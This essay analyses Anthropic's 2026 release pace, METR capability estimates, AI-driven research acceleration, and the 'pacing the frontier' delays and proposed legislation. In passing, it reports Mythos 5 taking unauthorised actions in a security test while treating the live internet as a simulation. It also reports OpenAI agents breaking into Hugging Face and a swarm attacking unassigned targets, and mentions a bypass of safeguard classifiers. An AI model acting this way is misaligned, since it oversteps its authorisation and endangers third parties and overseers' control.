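According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured as of January 2026, about five hours. Early in February METR reported about six and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which put OpenAI ahead until METR estimated about twelve hours for Opus 4.6. That estimate is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 might have been slightly worse than GPT-5.2 or many times better. The trend over a longer period is clearer. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated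 estimates, puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Opus 4.5 was not obviously ahead on the broader ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written a few months later about Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd observed that Anthropic had been lagging on that index and might just have caught up. Opus 4.5 therefore led for a time on long software tasks, but probably not overall. Mythos Preview was far stronger, but its release was restricted, so it did not advance the public frontier.

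Fable 5.2 is the strongest candidate for a general lead. On 4 December 2026, 25 days after its release, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) reported an AECI score of 179.4 for it and called it the best publicly available model. In the comparison Anthropic published at launch, the model also had the highest score, 49.1%, on FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition that grades software changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic produced both the AECI and the comparison, so this is weaker evidence than METR's measurements of Opus 4.5.

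Lifland also noted that Anthropic had disclosed a score of 186.3 for an internal model. The gap of about seven points represents roughly three months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic had gone from a 2024 launch that at best put it slightly ahead of OpenAI to having the top public score on its own index and a stronger internal model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such comparisons are getting harder to make as the models become too capable for the tests.

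### Possible causes of the faster releases

One reason for the shorter intervals may be that Anthropic doesn't repeat pre-training, the longest stage of training, for every release. It can instead further train the base model that pre-training produced and sell the result under a new number. A commenter replying to Lifland read a graph that Anthropic published in December as confirming that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 share one pre-training run. If so, Fable 5 was a refinement of Mythos Preview. Reusing a base would explain the closely spaced releases, but it wouldn't by itself explain the gains.

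METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress, which means better methods rather than more computing, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, he wrote, "including some that advanced the frontier", and outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan thus plainly acknowledged, though in passing, that Anthropic's releases had advanced the frontier, which the company's early statements said it wished to avoid.

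Mythos may still have been an unusually large model. Todd inferred this from its price, which was about five times higher, and suggested that a big training run could have brought forward gains that Anthropic could not repeat. This is compatible with METR's finding, because compute that grows steadily over the years can reach customers through occasional large models. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new methods, so more of it can speed up progress even if little goes into the final model.

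METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It described this estimate as substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

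*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in methods. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra took a range of two to three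 for methods, which gives four to nine for labour. She raised this to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff gave estimates of the speedup as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers' output has more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. That would still be far below a tenfold speedup, and other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

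Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, found in data OpenAI published in November that its researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI were doubling the pace of progress at one company, one would expect clear signs of it at the other. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since researchers might use AI to choose better experiments or might lack the computing power to run more. Still, the OpenAI data make it harder to treat heavy use of AI, or a large volume of code, as proof of faster research.

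Competition could shorten the intervals between releases without speeding up research, by leading a company to release a finished model sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 5 February 2026 and again on 22 September, but this is weak evidence of a race. Anthropic released models on 13 dates in 2026. If OpenAI had as many release dates, and both companies picked weekdays at random, there would be about a one in six chance of their sharing at least two dates, and a higher chance if both avoid Mondays and Fridays. Even if the timing was deliberate, the dates don't show which company was responding to the other. A company with a model ready can also move its launch by a few days to get some of the press coverage, which would hardly affect how fast AI improves.

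## Models restricted, held back or delayed in 2025 and 2026

Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The company has since slowed down in several other ways. Delaying training postpones new capabilities, but if Anthropic delays only a release, it can still use the finished model to build the next one, unless it also limits its own staff's use.

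### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In February 2025 Anthropic postponed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, according to a profile of the company that *Time* magazine published a year later. Shortly before the planned launch, a trial had suggested that the model might help terrorists make biological weapons, and Anthropic waited until it was satisfied that the model would not. The delay was a small part of the 125 days between that model and its predecessor.

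Mythos Preview never went on general sale. From 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and 63 days later it released Fable 5. That gap was longer than the 2026 average of 50 days between leading models, so the restriction affected what the public could use. But Anthropic restricted the model because of the danger of misuse, and the same reasoning would not have held back an equally powerful model that was poor at hacking.

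The commercial cost of giving up two months of general sales is hard to judge, because Anthropic may not have had the computing capacity to serve many more customers. Even in June, it planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscription plans after two weeks and put it back when capacity allowed.

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When they detect one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the rest.

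Splitting the model into Fable and Mythos also brought the launch forward. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". For customers, this meant that the classifiers blocked some harmless questions and that Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from their use of these models for 30 days.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off both models to comply with a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the two models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order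 came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It complied but disagreed, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Access began to return on 1 July, after 19 days. The interruption slowed the public frontier for a while, but it isn't evidence of restraint by Anthropic.

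### The summer training pause and the September essay

Anthropic's first known pause in training during this period came that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it disclosed in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

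Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because a pause in training affects models that are still months from sale. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI had also paused some training, for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these were good first steps but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

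On 12 September, Amodei asked for something of that kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

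He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the access that an employee would have. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
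3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. Models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about how alignment fails, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

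This argument is reasonable for alignment research. A year's delay in 2023 would have pushed dangerous models back by a year, but researchers would have spent that year studying models from which they could learn little. The argument is weaker for the other benefit Amodei claims for pacing, time for public debate, because governments could have used that time in 2023 too. Anthropic also wrote in March 2023 that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress, so it presumably saw some value in extra time even then.

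In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, an American scholar of political communication, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing can make the harms of AI worse, but argued that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because they can call on serious government penalties.

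METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic partly supports Karpf. The evaluators had access inside the company and published criticism of it, but Anthropic could still remove most of the evidence they had found most informative. Amodei had also called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, so he and Karpf may disagree less about the law than about the value of voluntary arrangements.

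### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after it, with new Sonnet and Haiku models in between. The company says that pacing differs from pausing. Amodei had written that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this, but that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

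By that definition, no single release breaks the promise. Opus 5.5 is particularly weak evidence of hypocrisy, because Anthropic must have finished or nearly finished training it before the essay came out. But the definition contains no number, so a company could follow it without releasing models any less often. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart, almost exactly the year's average gap between releases.

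Anthropic also said it had held back skills in Fable 5.2 that could speed up AI research. This addresses Amodei's worry about self-improvement more directly than delaying the launch would, because it limits what other developers can do with the model. It would slow Anthropic's research only if its own staff worked under the same limit.

Four days before the launch, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the filing for its November stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Constantin (2026) went further in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, writing that the company had said it already met that definition. Amodei had cited this acceleration as his first reason to slow down.

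### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei (2026) acknowledged "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. Amodei wrote that this works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Critics of the Claude 3 launch had said much the same in 2024. Amodei thought that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling the tension but that its record supported the strategy overall.

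In a footnote, Amodei added that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that if Anthropic can influence others from second place, it has less reason to lead. He added that by leading, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also reads Amodei's essay as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Amodei did not go that far, and denied that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

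Amodei then described three separate delays:

- Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy, and better alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He gave no end date.
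- It limited internal use of one frontier model while it went on testing and strengthened its monitoring.

News reports often confused the release pause with the six-week training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to public release, although it also quotes Amodei's sentences on the release pause, which don't include that figure. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release pause, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) led with the training delay. Constantin wrote in a headline that the next model had slipped to January, but pre-training is due to begin then, so the model itself will arrive later. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused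 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes the paragraph on pre-training, which makes clear that the six weeks apply to training.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, it has put half of that lead at risk. Six weeks is slightly less than the 50 days between leading Claude models in 2026. The recent rate of about 29 AECI points a year amounts to a little over three points in six weeks, which is most of the gain from a typical release.

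However, the delay may not reduce the number of releases, because Anthropic can keep refining its existing base models, as it apparently did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. For a new generation, the more natural comparison is the 383 days between Claude 4 and Fable 5, and six weeks is about a ninth of that.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is a good reason to believe Anthropic moved the date, but it doesn't show how much research the company gave up. The staff changes are harder to dismiss as ordinary scheduling. According to Constantin, dozens of technical employees had already switched from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and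 more than 100 others were now doing the same, including some of the most senior people in capabilities research.

Release dates alone won't distinguish the release pause from an ordinary wait before 1 February. At the average interval for 2026, the next leading model would be due around 29 December, and a wait as long as the year's longest, 84 days, would last until 1 February. The pause may also widen the gap between the models Anthropic uses and those it sells.

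Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but shareholders apparently did not expect the delays to do the business much harm.

### The 14-day wait and the proposed law

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Unlike a delay in release, the wait acts directly on that process, which worried him in September. But researchers can still use the previous model during the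 two weeks, so they go without only the new model's improvements over it.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, who writes about AI risk, was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He then supposed that six more generations of Claude remained once self-improvement took off, which he considered optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, so if he is roughly right about the number of generations, the total delay would be far shorter than the year or two Amodei had said could make a great difference.

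Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than Anthropic has adopted for itself. He proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, at least four times Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. Even 60 days is longer than the average interval between leading Claude models this year. Amodei argues for a law because a company that waited that long alone might fall behind, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic can't wait longer than 14 days.

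The wait is one of five principles he proposed for federal legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. Johnson reported that, for pacing, Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred to block the training and deployment of models until their safeguards are ready. This would reward companies for making their technology safer. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

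In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it didn't go far enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by America alone could not last long enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Both men worry about China, and their disagreement depends mainly on how long alignment will take. Amodei's plan might work within the American lead if a year or two is enough, but if alignment takes a decade, six weeks and 14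 days would make little difference.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the opposite side. Axios reported in December that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company shapes the rules to suit itself and keep out competitors. Anthropic could bear the cost of audits and risk assessments more easily than a start-up could, but other parts of the plan fit the charge poorly. Companies seeking protection usually want one federal rule and a shield from lawsuits, whereas Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability.
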